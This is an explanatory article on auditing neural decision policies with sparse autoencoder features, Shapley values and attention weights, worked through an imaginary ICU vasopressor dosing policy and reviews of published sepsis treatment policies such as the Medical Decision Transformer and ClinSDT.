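# Auditing a Decision Policy's Reasoning with Sparse Autoencoder Features and Attribution Methods

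## What is audited and how the three tools work

A decision policy is a trained model that turns a situation into an action, such as a drug dose, a robot movement, or an answer to a question. Most such models today are neural networks, whose outputs come with no explanation of how they were produced. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained networks, commonly use three tools to work this out. Sparse autoencoders break a network's internal numbers into parts that people may be able to name. Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the credit for an output among the factors that went into it. Attention weights show how heavily a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, draws on each part of its input.

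The three tools can give an auditor different answers about the same policy. A policy small enough to calculate by hand shows why.

### Policies, recommendations and audits

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) gives the usual notation. A deterministic policy maps each state $s$ to one action, $\pi(s)=a$, while a stochastic policy maps each state to a probability for every action, $\pi(a\mid s)$. A recommendation is an action that the policy proposes and somebody else can refuse, such as a dose that a clinician may overrule. A robot arm's movements are not recommendations, because nobody approves each one beforehand.

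The policy's reasoning here means the computation between input and action. A language model may also write an explanation alongside its answer, but that explanation is another output and may not match the computation. An audit of reasoning tries to find out which information drove a dose and whether it should have, whereas an audit of outcomes would count how often the doses were right. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall et al., 2026) says that when a classifier flags machine-written essays, an instructor or compliance officer should be able to look inside a decision, understand what the classifier relies on, and stress-test it. The same requirement applies to policies.

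For example, an imaginary policy for an intensive care unit reads a patient's record every hour and recommends lowering, keeping or raising the dose of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. Internally, it computes one score. It recommends raising the dose if the score is above 5, lowering it if the score is below 0, and keeping it the same otherwise.

In *Transformer-Based Reinforcement Learning for Phase I Dose Allocation*, Yuan (2026) trained a policy with the same three actions for phase I trials, which look for the highest dose of a new drug that patients tolerate, and tested it in simulations. The policy reads one token (one item in a transformer's input sequence) per dose level, containing the number of patients treated at that level and the number who had dose-limiting side effects. Once the trial has its planned number of patients, a fixed statistical procedure outside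 the network picks the final dose. An audit of the network's internals would miss that choice, so an auditor has to decide first which parts of the system count as the policy.

### Why single neurons mix meanings

For every input, each layer of a network produces an activation, a vector of numbers. Each number, or neuron, usually stands for several things, though an auditor would like it to stand for one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that is active for the colour blue, academic citations and the word "the". The standard explanation is superposition. According to *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026), a policy represents far more quantities than a layer has neurons, so each neuron mixes parts of many quantities and each quantity spreads over several neurons.

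To see the problem, suppose one layer of the dosing policy has two neurons but represents three things: $a$, how fast blood pressure is falling; $b$, how fast lactate is rising (lactate builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen); and $c$, how ready the patient is to come off the drug. The layer stores $a$ along the direction $(1,0)$, $b$ along $(0,1)$ and $c$ along $(-0.6,-0.8)$. A patient with $a=3$ and $b=1$ produces the activation $(3,1)$. A patient with only $c=2$ produces $(-1.2,-1.6)$. The first neuron's value changes in both cases, for unrelated reasons. A value of 1.8 on that neuron could mean moderately falling pressure ($a=1.8$), or steeply falling pressure in a patient who otherwise looks ready to come off the drug ($a=3$, $c=2$).

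### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to recover the separate directions. It has an encoder, which turns an activation $x$ into a list of feature strengths, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from them:

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{x}=b_{\text{dec}}+\sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\,u_i .$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each $u_i$ is the direction of one feature, $f_i(x)$ is how strongly that feature is active, and the $m$ directions together form the dictionary. There are more features than neurons, often several times more. Training minimises

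$$\mathcal{L}(x)=\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x),$$

where the left-hand term penalises bad reconstruction, the right-hand term penalises activity, and a larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer features on. Nobody supplies labels. There are variants: as Metzger, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, explain, some versions drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ strongest features, and others learn a threshold below which a feature counts as off.

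For the dosing policy, an encoder whose rows are the three directions above, with all biases at zero, computes three quantities from two neurons. The activation $(3,1)$ gives 3, 1 and $-2.6$, which ReLU turns into the code $(3,1,0)$, and the decoder rebuilds $(3,1)$ exactly. The activation $(-1.2,-1.6)$ gives the code $(0,0,2)$.

This works only because $c$ is rarely active together with the others. For the patient with $a=3$ and $c=2$, the same encoder returns $(1.8,0,0.2)$, so an auditor would mistake severe trouble for moderate trouble. The penalty also lowers the strengths slightly. With $\lambda=0.1$, the loss for the activation $(3,1)$ is lowest when the strengths are 2.95 and 0.95. More seriously, if falling pressure and rising lactate nearly always came together in a ratio of three to one, a single merged direction could rebuild $(3,1)$ with a total activity of 3.16 instead of 4,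 and training would favour it. The auditor would then find one feature for "deterioration" in a policy that represents two things.

A dictionary depends on the data as well as the policy, and two training runs may learn different dictionaries. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) states more generally that the evidence supports a sparse basis that reconstructs the training data well, but does not establish that this basis corresponds to a unique set of concepts.

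### How features get names

A real dictionary comes without the labels $a$, $b$ and $c$. It holds directions, and somebody has to work out what they mean.

The oldest way to label a feature is to look at the inputs on which it is most active and write down what they have in common. Metzger and colleagues point out that the label depends heavily on who writes it. For a feature that is active for "chest pain", "ST segment" and "troponin", one physician might write "myocardial infarction" and another "unstable angina". Metzger and colleagues recommend recording the disagreement and reporting how often raters agree, instead of taking a majority vote.

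Language models now do much of this work. Dugan and colleagues give a model snippets of text from across a feature's range of activity, with the active words marked, and ask for a description of at most 20 words. To test the description, they give the model 50 documents and ask it to guess, from the description alone, how active the feature is in each. The feature's score is the rank correlation between these guesses and its true activity, and their stricter classifiers use only features that score above 0.7. A high score means that the description predicts when the feature is active, but it does not show how the feature affects the output.

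A fixed rule can replace both. Ahmed and colleagues start from a list of concepts, such as "the gripper is closing next", and name a feature after a concept if its precision and recall are both high enough. Precision is the share of the feature's firings on which the concept is true, and recall is the share of the concept's occurrences on which the feature fires. The name must then pass the same test on recordings that were not used to choose it. For example, if a feature of the dosing policy fires in 200 patient-hours and pressure is falling in 190 of them, its precision is 0.95. If pressure is falling in 1,000 patient-hours in total, its recall is only 0.19. "Pressure falling" is then a fair name when the feature is on, but the auditor learns very little when it is off, because it is off in about four fifths of the patient-hours when pressure is falling. The rule also cannot identify any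 concept that its designers left off the list.

### Ablation and steering

Feature names and activity levels come from observing the model without changing it. Researchers can also change a feature and observe the effect. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) describes the main ways to do this. Zero-ablation sets a feature to zero, and mean-ablation sets it to a reference average. Steering adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the activation, though other researchers steer by fixing the feature at a chosen value while the model runs. Patching copies the feature's value from a different input.

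Suppose the later layers of the dosing policy compute twice the first neuron plus the second. In terms of features, this is $2a+b-2c$, or $2a+b$ for patients in whom $c$ is off. The patient with $a=3$ and $b=1$ scores 7, and the policy recommends raising the dose. Setting $a$ to zero lowers the score to 1 and changes the recommendation to "keep". Setting $b$ to zero instead lowers the score to 6, and the policy still recommends raising the dose. An ordinary patient with $a=1$ and $b=1$ scores 3, and the recommendation is "keep", but fixing $a$ at 3 raises the score to 7 and changes the recommendation to "raise".

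The edit passes through a sparse autoencoder that rebuilds activations imperfectly, and the reconstruction error alone can shift the output. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) therefore compares each edited run with one that encodes and decodes the activation without editing it. Guo and colleagues add the reconstruction error back in, so that only the edit differs. Steering also needs controls, so Ahmed and colleagues push other features and random directions equally hard. If those move the robot just as much, the effect isn't specific to the named feature.

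Even with controls, a strong push may create an activation that no real patient would produce. The result then shows how the later layers respond to that activation, which may have little to do with how the policy normally reaches a dose.

### Shapley values

Ablating one feature at a time gives odd results when features work together or stand in for one another. Shapley values handle this by averaging. Imagine switching the features from baseline values to their actual values one after another, and noting how much the score changes at each switch. The Shapley value of a feature is its average change over all possible orders. Written over subsets $S$ of the $p$ features, it is

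$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\bigr],$$

where $N$ is the full set of features and $v(S)$ is the score when the features in $S$ have their actual values and the rest sit at the baseline. The values always add up to the actual score minus the baseline score. SHAP is the usual family of methods for computing or approximating them.

Most people apply SHAP to input variables such as blood pressure, where it explains "input-output sensitivity or feature importance" (*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, 2026) but not the internal mechanism. The formula can also assign credit to things other than inputs. Zheng and Raskutti (2026), in *MinShap*, write it out for sparse autoencoder features. To evaluate a subset $S$ of features, their version encodes the activation, sets every feature outside $S$ to zero, decodes the result,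 and runs the rest of the network.

For a linear score the sum collapses. Switching feature $j$ from its mean to its actual value changes the score by its weight times the difference, whichever features have already switched, so every order gives the same number:

$$\phi_j=w_j\,(x_j-\bar{x}_j).$$

In a reference group where $a$ and $b$ both average 1, the patient with $a=3$ and $b=1$ gets contributions of $2(3-1)=4$ and $1(1-1)=0$. These add up to 4, the difference between the patient's score of 7 and the average score of 3. Feature $b$ is active and the policy uses it, but its contribution is zero because the patient's value equals the group average. Against a baseline of zero, the contributions would be 6 and 1, which add up to the full score of 7. Both baselines are valid, and the choice depends on whether we want to explain the patient's difference from the average or the whole score.

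The difference from ablation appears when scores are nonlinear. Suppose the policy reacts only when both features are present, with score $4ab$. At $(1,1)$ with baseline $(0,0)$, the feature added first contributes 0 and the one added second contributes 4, so each averages 2 over the two orders. The table gives the other cases, along with the loss from returning one feature to its baseline while the other stays fixed.

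| Score | Actual $(a,b)$ | Baseline | Shapley values of $a$, $b$ | Loss from resetting $a$ alone, $b$ alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2a+b$ | (3, 1) | (1, 1) | 4, 0 | 4, 0 |
| $4ab$ | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 2, 2 | 4, 4 |
| $4ab$ | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 0, 4 | 0, 4 |
| $4\max(a,b)$ | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |

With $4ab$ and a zero baseline, ablating either feature removes the whole score of 4, so the two losses add up to 8. Changing the baseline to $(1,0)$ moves all the Shapley credit to $b$, although the policy and the patient have not changed. Setting $a$ to zero would still remove 4, so an auditor who computes Shapley values against one baseline and ablates to another can find a disagreement that comes only from the difference in baselines.

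With $4\max(a,b)$, either feature is enough alone, so removing just one changes nothing, yet Shapley values give each a credit of 2. An auditor who relied on single ablations would conclude that neither feature matters. Only ablating both together shows that the score depends on them. Zheng and Raskutti give a related example with three variables in a chain, each equal to the previous one plus noise, where only the last directly affects the outcome. Once the last is known, the others add nothing, but the Shapley values are 2/6, 5/6 and 11/6. They propose taking the minimum contribution over all orders instead of the average. The minimum is zero for a redundant variable, but it would also be zero for both features in the $\max$ example, so it suits variable selection better than auditing.

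Shapley values can also take too much computation, because the number of feature subsets grows from four with two features to about a million with twenty. Beechey and Simsek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, call this an obstacle to using Shapley values on policies and propose a faster approximation. The linear identity avoids the problem, and Xie and Al-Moubayed use it to compute exact Shapley values for a dictionary of 32,768 features in GPT-2 Small, an early language model.

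Xie and Al-Moubayed's linear score, however, comes from a probe, a simple classifier that they trained on the features to predict whether a film review is positive. Ahmed and colleagues use the same identity to split an alarm score that they fitted on top of a robot policy. In both studies the split is exact for the added readout, but whether it also holds for what the network itself does next has to be tested. Xie and Al-Moubayed went on to test this by intervention.

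An auditor also has to state what an attribution explains. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) distinguish three targets for a reinforcement learning agent: its behaviour, the outcomes it obtains, and its predictions. A low potassium reading could matter a great deal to a patient's expected outcome and not at all to the dose the policy picks, so calling the reading "important" without naming the target would mislead readers.

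### Attention weights

A transformer processes a sequence of positions, for instance one per measurement in a patient's record. To update one position it compares a query vector $q$ from that position with a key vector $k_j$ from each position it can draw on, turns the results into shares that add up to one, and uses the shares to mix the value vectors $v_j$:

$$\alpha_j=\frac{\exp(q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_l \exp(q\cdot k_l/\sqrt{d})},\qquad \text{output}=\sum_j \alpha_j v_j .$$

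Here $d$ is the dimension of the key vectors, and the shares $\alpha_j$ are the attention weights. These weights require no extra computation, and they look like a list of what mattered.

The formula shows why the two can differ. The weight determines how much of a position's information is passed on, while the value vector determines what that information is. *Decision Transformer Interpretability*, a blog post on policies built as transformers, describes these as separate circuits. Suppose the dosing policy gives a weight of 0.7 to the previous dose and 0.3 to a lactate result from six hours ago. At a weight of 1, the dose's value vector would raise the score by 0.1 and the lactate result's would raise it by 2. The contributions are therefore $0.7\times0.1=0.07$ for the dose and $0.3\times2=0.6$ for the lactate result, which contributes more than eight times as much with less than half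 the weight.

Attention weights are also never negative, as *Attention-Based Explainability for Structure-Property Relationships* (2025) notes, whereas the sign of a Shapley value shows whether an input pushed the output up or down. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) cites a proof that attention weights cannot be Shapley values. One reason is that a position that makes no difference to the output must have a Shapley value of zero, but the exponential in the attention formula never gives a weight of exactly zero.

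Attention weights and attribution scores do disagree in real models. *Ring-based Spatial Transformer* (2026), a study of how buildings affect pedestrian flow, reports that attention ranked the zone within 100 metres as the most important, while SHAP found that variables from that zone contributed little to the predictions. The cause remained unclear. *Early Sepsis Detection Using Heterogeneous Structured ICU Data with Explainable Deep Learning* reports a milder disagreement. Both methods highlighted heart rate, arterial pressure, oxygen saturation and lactate, but attention sometimes gave more weight to vital signs that staff record often, and SHAP to laboratory values that directly moved the risk score. The best-known general result is by Jain and Wallace, who showed that attention weights often fail to correlate with gradient-based importance and that very different weights can produce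 the same output. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* concludes that attention is good for generating hypotheses but should not count as a faithful explanation. Generating hypotheses seems the right use for it. A near-zero weight does show that little information passed directly from one position to another in that step, though the same information may have travelled through a third position.

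### A combined audit

Each tool covers a gap left by the others, so it makes sense to use them in sequence. The procedure for the dosing policy would be as follows.

1. Record activations. The auditor runs the policy on a large set of patient records and stores the activations of a chosen layer with the recommendations, setting some patients aside for later tests. Position matters here. Ahmed and colleagues encode every position separately, because the same feature can mean one thing where the network represents the scene and another where it writes the coming action.
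2. Fit a dictionary. This means training a sparse autoencoder on the stored activations and checking how much it fails to rebuild. For large language models, according to Metzger and colleagues, it typically takes 500 to 3,000 hours of computing on one graphics processor.
3. Name the features, by whatever method, and test the names on the patients set aside.
4. Attribute the recommendation. The auditor picks a target (here the score for raising the dose) and a baseline, and computes Shapley values. For the patient above they are 4 for "pressure falling" and 0 for "lactate rising".
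5. Trace attention. This step shows where in the record the "pressure falling" feature got its information. Raw weights will not do. The auditor multiplies each weight by what the corresponding value vector adds along the feature's direction.
6. Intervene. Resetting "pressure falling" to its average should lower the score from 7 to 3 and change the recommendation to "keep". Features with small attributions should make little difference, alone or in combination, and random directions should do no better than chance.

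The last step can overturn the conclusions of the earlier ones. If the recommendation does not change after the ablation, possible causes include a redundant feature elsewhere, a mismatched baseline, a probe that picks up information the policy does not use, or a dictionary that has split one quantity across several features. Identifying the cause takes further ablations, so in practice an auditor would go through the steps more than once.

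No published study appears to have run the whole procedure on one policy. Researchers have mostly studied the tools separately. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) fits a dictionary to a small agent that picks shapes and buckets, with an extra training term that makes the features predict the agent's action. This term makes the features more relevant to behaviour, but it also partly builds in their association with the action. *ReShap* (2026) applies only Shapley values, to a policy's inputs, and *Attention-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning and Clustering for Interpretable Sepsis Treatment* (2026) uses attention to show which variables a treatment policy picks out.

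Studies more often combine two of the tools, though in models that classify or predict. *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability* (2026) scores sparse autoencoder features in clinical language models with six attribution methods, including a gradient version of SHAP. Sula (2026), in *Faithful Attention Attribution in Vision Transformers*, investigates whether such features can make attention-based explanations of image classifiers more faithful. Oded and Shahar (2026), in *INTERVenE*, go beyond attention maps to explain a model that predicts complications in intensive care. They attach transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but predict a block's output from its input, and keep the model's own output bit-for-bit identical. They then multiply each feature by its gradient to score the input tokens. They caution that the scores summarise local sensitivity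 and do not fully account for any individual prediction.

*Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) compares all three tools. Its models predict death, readmission and length of stay from intensive care records, so they are not policies. For each method, the researchers replaced each of the events it ranked highest with the patient's nearest other measurement of the same variable, then measured how far the prediction moved. On a standard transformer, the average shift was 0.086 for the sparse autoencoder, 0.053 for attention and 0.009 for TimeSHAP, a version of SHAP for sequences, compared with 0.002 for events picked at random. On another architecture, STraTS, the sparse autoencoder's average shift was 0.016, level with attention but below TimeSHAP at 0.029 and two gradient methods at about 0.07.

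The comparison somewhat favours the sparse autoencoder, because it came with a selector that Yeo and colleagues had trained to find features whose removal changes the prediction. Attention weights get no such training. The selector doesn't fully explain the result, since the same training on raw activations gave only 0.038. This kind of comparison shows which method finds influential events, but not whether an auditor who used all three together would understand the model better.

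### Five claims an audit can make

Reports on interpretability often slide from a modest finding to a much larger one. For the dosing policy, the possible claims in order of rising strength are:

1. The "pressure falling" feature is active for this patient.
2. Its name is right.
3. The recommendation depends on it.
4. It belongs to a process that predicts what the policy will do in new situations.
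5. Knowing about it improves oversight.

Activity only requires running the encoder. Even so, the claim is relative to one dictionary, as the merged "deterioration" feature showed.

A feature's name needs to be tested on inputs that were not used to choose it, preferably edited ones. Nurses measure blood pressure more often when it is falling, so a feature that tracks the number of measurements would pass most tests for "pressure falling". An auditor can tell which one the feature tracks by lowering the recorded pressures while keeping the number of measurements fixed, and then, separately, changing the number of measurements but not the pressures. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, 2026) applies this idea to image models with a score that measures whether a feature responds selectively, and in the expected direction, when the named attribute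 of a picture changes.

Data on which features are active can't establish which ones the output depends on, however much data there is. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are equal in every recorded patient. The scores $2a+b$ and $3a$ then fit the records equally well, but only the first depends on $b$. Guo and colleagues prove a general version: natural inputs reveal how the output responds only along the directions in which activations vary, and an intervention may move activations along others. They illustrate this with Gemma-2-9B, a Google language model, completing "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature that a statistical discovery method ranked first barely changed the 0.349 probability of "Turkish", while ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. They chose the example after the fact, so it shows that such cases occur but not how common they are.

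Intervention experiments also establish less than authors tend to assume. In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) examined ten papers that make causal claims about the insides of networks and found none with a dedicated section on the assumptions under which its evidence would support those claims. The papers relied instead on ablation effects and similar measures, but "validation is not identification," Lin and Liu write. In a larger check of 30 papers, two human coders reached the same broad result, though the exact counts depended on the coding rules.

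To predict how the policy will behave in new situations, the auditor has to commit to an account of what it computes, and that account may be wrong. If the policy computes $2a+b$, a patient with $a=1$ and $b=6$ will score 8 and get a higher dose, even if no patient in the records had steady pressure and rapidly rising lactate. This prediction could fail even if every ablation worked on the original patients. Joshi and colleagues argue that if editing an activation makes a language model refuse, this supports a claim about the conditions tested, but doesn't show that the effect carries over to new attempts to get round the model's safeguards. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) argues that the field has no coherent account of when a finding about one model should hold for another.

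Better oversight is a claim about the people or automated agents who supervise the policy, so testing it takes a different kind of experiment, one that measures whether they find faults, reject bad recommendations or change release decisions. A correct account of the policy could fail to improve these outcomes because it is too long to read at a bedside or makes a wrong dose look well reasoned, while a partly mistaken one could still help if it sends an engineer to the right place. Metzger and colleagues describe sparse autoencoders as "post hoc auditing tools rather than clinical validation tools", meaning the features can raise suspicions about a recommendation but cannot establish that it is correct or safe. Only a trial with clinicians can show whether those who see "pressure falling: 4" next to a recommendation reject more of the wrong ones than those who see the recommendation alone.

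## Sepsis treatment policies explained by attention and Shapley values

Sepsis, the body's extreme reaction to an infection, is a common test case for treatment policies. Doctors decide every few hours how much intravenous fluid and vasopressor to give, and hospitals hold records of many thousands of such decisions. Researchers have trained policies on those records and tried to explain the recommended doses. The two policies described here, the Medical Decision Transformer and ClinSDT, are research systems tested only on stored records, so no patient in either study received a dose that a model had chosen.

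### Learning doses from hospital records

Trying out doses on patients would be dangerous, so researchers use offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on a fixed set of past decisions. *Empowering Clinicians with Medical Decision Transformers* (Abdul Rahman, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) develops the Medical Decision Transformer using the records of 19,633 patients with sepsis from MIMIC-III, a public intensive care database. About 9% of these patients had died. The researchers divided each stay into four-hour steps and recorded 43 variables per step, such as vital signs and laboratory results, along with the doses clinicians gave. They grouped the doses of fluids and vasopressors into five levels each, giving 25 possible actions.

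The simplest policy would predict the clinician's next dose from the patient's history. This is behaviour cloning, and it copies bad decisions along with good ones. A decision transformer also learns to predict the next dose, but its training input includes whether the patient survived, along with the patient's states and earlier doses. In use, the operator sets the outcome to "survived", and the network returns the dose that best fits a stay the patient survived.

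The Medical Decision Transformer accepts short-term goals as well. These are target values for SAPS II, a severity score on which higher means sicker, split into seven parts for the heart and circulation, lungs, nervous system, kidneys, liver, blood and everything else. In training, the network reads the scores that the patient actually had one step later. Afterwards a clinician can enter the scores that they would like to see. The policy is therefore a distribution over doses,

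$$P(a_t \mid s_{\le t},\, r_{\le t},\, k_{\le t},\, a_{<t}),$$

where $s$ stands for the patient's states, $a$ for doses, $r$ for the desired outcome and $k$ for the target scores.

This training teaches the network which doses accompanied survival, which may not be the doses that caused it. Patients who received little vasopressor were often less ill to begin with. Attention maps and Shapley values cannot correct for this, because they explain how the policy chooses doses, not how doses affect patients. Setting survival as the desired outcome also changes the doses less than one might expect. Over 91% of the recorded stays ended in survival, and Abdul Rahman and colleagues suggest that this is why their policy largely imitates the clinicians. In a simulation that used a second network to predict each patient's response, the policy's estimated final severity score was 40.31, against 40.50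 for behaviour cloning.

### Relevance maps

To explain a dose, Abdul Rahman and colleagues adapted a method by Hila Chefer, Shir Gur and Lior Wolf that combines attention weights with gradients. The gradient for an attention weight is the rate at which the output would change if that weight grew slightly. In each layer, the method multiplies every weight by its gradient, sets negative products to zero, and averages over the attention heads (the separate attention computations that run side by side in a layer). It then updates a table of relevance scores $R$, which starts with each position relevant only to itself:

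$$\bar{A}=\mathbb{E}_h\bigl[(\nabla A\odot A)^{+}\bigr],\qquad R\leftarrow R+\bar{A}R .$$

For the imaginary dosing policy, these products equal the contributions calculated earlier, so the old lactate result gets a higher relevance than the previous dose despite its smaller attention weight. The update also counts information that passes through intermediate positions. Suppose the current position's product for the lactate position is 0.6 in the second layer, and the lactate position's product for an earlier fluid dose is 0.5 in the first. The fluid dose then receives a relevance of $0.6\times0.5=0.3$, even if the current position never attended to it directly.

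Setting negative products to zero leaves only the evidence for the recommended dose on the map. If the lactate result had lowered that dose's score, its product would be negative and the map would leave it blank, so a doctor reading the map could miss this evidence against the dose.

The published map covers one patient and explains the fifth dose. The second and third time steps have the highest relevance, and the liver score stands out among the seven target scores. Abdul Rahman and colleagues hope that such maps will let clinicians notice when a recommendation is based on clinically irrelevant inputs, but one map is weak evidence that they will. Somebody also supplies the liver score to the policy as a target, so we can infer little about the state of the patient's liver from the score's high relevance. An auditor could check the map by changing only the liver target and seeing whether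 the dose changes.

### The dispute over attention

Methods of this kind exist because many researchers stopped trusting plain attention weights. In 2019, Jain and Wallace found that very different weights can produce the same output, and took this as a sign that the original weights were unlikely to be the reason for it. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied that year in *Attention is not not Explanation* that a network learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, so replacing the weights for one input at a time creates combinations that training might never produce. They also pointed out that a second possible explanation does not make the first one wrong.

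The disagreement is partly about what an explanation is for. If it only has to give one reasonable account of an output, Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply works. But an auditor usually wants to know whether a particular dose depended on a particular laboratory result, and attention weights are not enough to show this. Sofia Serrano and Noah Smith tested for such dependence by removing attention weights and checking whether the decision changed. Abdul Rahman and colleagues summarise the result as showing that the weights are only a noisy guide to which inputs matter.

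The early experiments mostly used text classifiers with a single attention layer on top. A transformer has several, and by the upper layers each position contains information from many others, so a high weight on a position no longer identifies the original input. Samira Abnar and Willem Zuidema proposed rollout, which combines the attention weights along all paths through the layers as if attention were a linear operation. Chefer and colleagues found that rollout also assigns importance to irrelevant inputs, and they then added gradients.

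Results from intensive care models support the use of gradients. In Yeo and colleagues' comparison, the average shift for attention fell from 0.053 on a standard transformer to 0.019 on a pretrained version. The average shift for integrated gradients, a method that sums gradients along a path from a baseline to the actual input, fell only from 0.060 to 0.051. The usefulness of attention thus depended on how the network had been trained, and an auditor could not have known this from the weights alone.

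### ClinSDT: tiny attention differences and puzzling ablations

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ClinSDT*, report plain attention weights but treat them as secondary to experiments that remove inputs. Their policy is a decision transformer with three extra inputs at each four-hour step. Fixed rules turn the patient's data into three short texts. Profile describes overall severity, Context describes the response to the last treatment, and Advisory lists the current risks. A small language model with fixed parameters converts each text into 896 numbers as input to the policy, but never recommends a dose itself.

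Training has two stages. In the first, the policy learns to imitate clinicians, while a separate network, the forecaster, learns to predict how patients respond. In the second, the forecaster evaluates doses within two levels of the clinician's dose, along with the policy's own proposal. If it predicts with high confidence that one of them would lead to a better severity score, the policy trains towards that dose. A bad recommendation may therefore come from an error in the forecaster, which studying the policy's attention would not reveal.

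Wu and colleagues compared attention between patients with high, medium and low initial severity. In the sickest group, relative attention was higher by 0.0031 for Profile and 0.0014 for Advisory, and lower by 0.0043 for the raw measurements. In the least sick group, attention to the measurements was higher by 0.0025. If these scores are shares of total attention, the largest is less than half a percentage point. Wu and colleagues also say that attention shifts towards the desired outcome, another input, in patients with low severity, but the score is nearly the same for them (+0.0016) as for the sickest patients (+0.0013). The scores have no margins of error. They are consistent with the policy attending more to the severity text for sicker patients, but they are far too small to establish it.

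The removal experiments produce much larger numbers. Wu and colleagues built a version of the system for every combination of the three texts and had each one treat simulated patients. The scores below are the predicted fall in SAPS II on MIMIC-III, so higher is better.

| Texts included | After 5 steps | After 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.56 | 1.53 |
| Profile | 1.36 | −0.25 |
| Context | 0.10 | 7.31 |
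| Advisory | 2.79 | 1.91 |
| Profile, Context | 0.09 | 1.10 |
| Profile, Advisory | 0.80 | 1.37 |
| Context, Advisory | 0.09 | 0.84 |
| All three | 1.36 | 8.75 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that the texts complement each other, since removing any one of them from the full system lowers the score by more than 7 points after ten steps. The other rows make this harder to believe. A system with no texts (1.53) scores higher than any system with two. Context alone reaches 7.31, but adding Advisory lowers the score to 0.84. After five steps, Advisory alone scores higher than the full system.

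The Shapley formula needs only these eight scores. Averaged over every order of adding the texts, Context contributes 4.43 points after ten steps, Advisory 1.87 and Profile 0.92, which add up to the difference between 1.53 and 8.75. The order reverses when only one text is removed, with Profile's removal lowering the score the most (7.91 points) and Context's the least (7.38). This happens because the texts interact strongly, as in the earlier example where a score needed two features at once.

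Neither ranking deserves much confidence, because each system's score comes from its own forecaster. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a difference between systems may come from the policy, the forecaster or both. The simulation also takes its desired outcome from the patient's recorded stay, which clinicians would not know in advance. Wu and colleagues leave use on future patients outside their study's scope. An auditor could test whether the finished policy relies on Profile by keeping the policy unchanged, replacing the Profile text with another patient's, and counting how often the dose changes.

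### What a Shapley value of a dose refers to

The Shapley values just calculated divide up a forecast of how patients will fare. They don't explain why any patient received a particular dose. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023) found the same confusion in earlier work, where several researchers had applied SHAP to an agent's value function, which predicts how well the agent will do, and had read the result as an explanation of the agent's behaviour or performance.

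Their counterexample is a small grid in which the best move is always north. The agent's vertical position still gets a Shapley value of −0.5 in one of the starting squares, because adding that information lowers the predicted return from 8.5 to 8. Yet the agent would move north and get the same return with or without it.

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, separate three targets: the action chosen, the outcome achieved and the outcome predicted. All three use the usual Shapley formula and differ in what they measure when the policy knows only a subset $C$ of the input variables. For the action, it is the average probability of choosing $a$ over all states that look the same on those variables,

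$$v_{\text{action}}(C)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\pi(a\mid S)\,\big|\,S_C=s_C\bigr].$$

For the predicted outcome, the value function's estimate replaces $\pi(a\mid S)$. For the achieved outcome, the measure is the return the policy collects if it acts on partial information every time it is in the state under study and on full information everywhere else.

An invented sepsis case shows how much the three can differ. A policy reads two variables, blood pressure (low or normal) and lactate (high or low), and the four combinations are equally common. It raises the vasopressor dose whenever pressure is low and ignores lactate. The patient has low pressure and high lactate, with a 60% chance of survival if the dose is raised and 50% if it isn't. A value function predicts survival of 60% for patients like this one, 80% for low pressure with low lactate, 70% for normal pressure with high lactate, and 90%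 for normal pressure with low lactate. The table gives all figures in percentage points.

| Target | Neither known | Pressure known | Lactate known | Both known | Shapley value of pressure | Shapley value of lactate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the dose goes up | 50 | 100 | 50 | 100 | +50 | 0 |
| Patient's chance of survival | 55 | 60 | 55 | 60 | +5 | 0 |
| Predicted chance of survival | 75 | 70 | 65 | 60 | −5 | −10 |

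Pressure has a positive Shapley value for the achieved outcome because using it leads the policy to give a helpful dose. It has a negative value for the predicted outcome because low pressure predicts a worse outcome. Lactate has the largest effect on the prediction but no effect on the dose. A doctor who saw the bottom row on a bedside screen under the heading "reasons for this dose" would conclude that lactate was the main reason, even though the policy had not used it.

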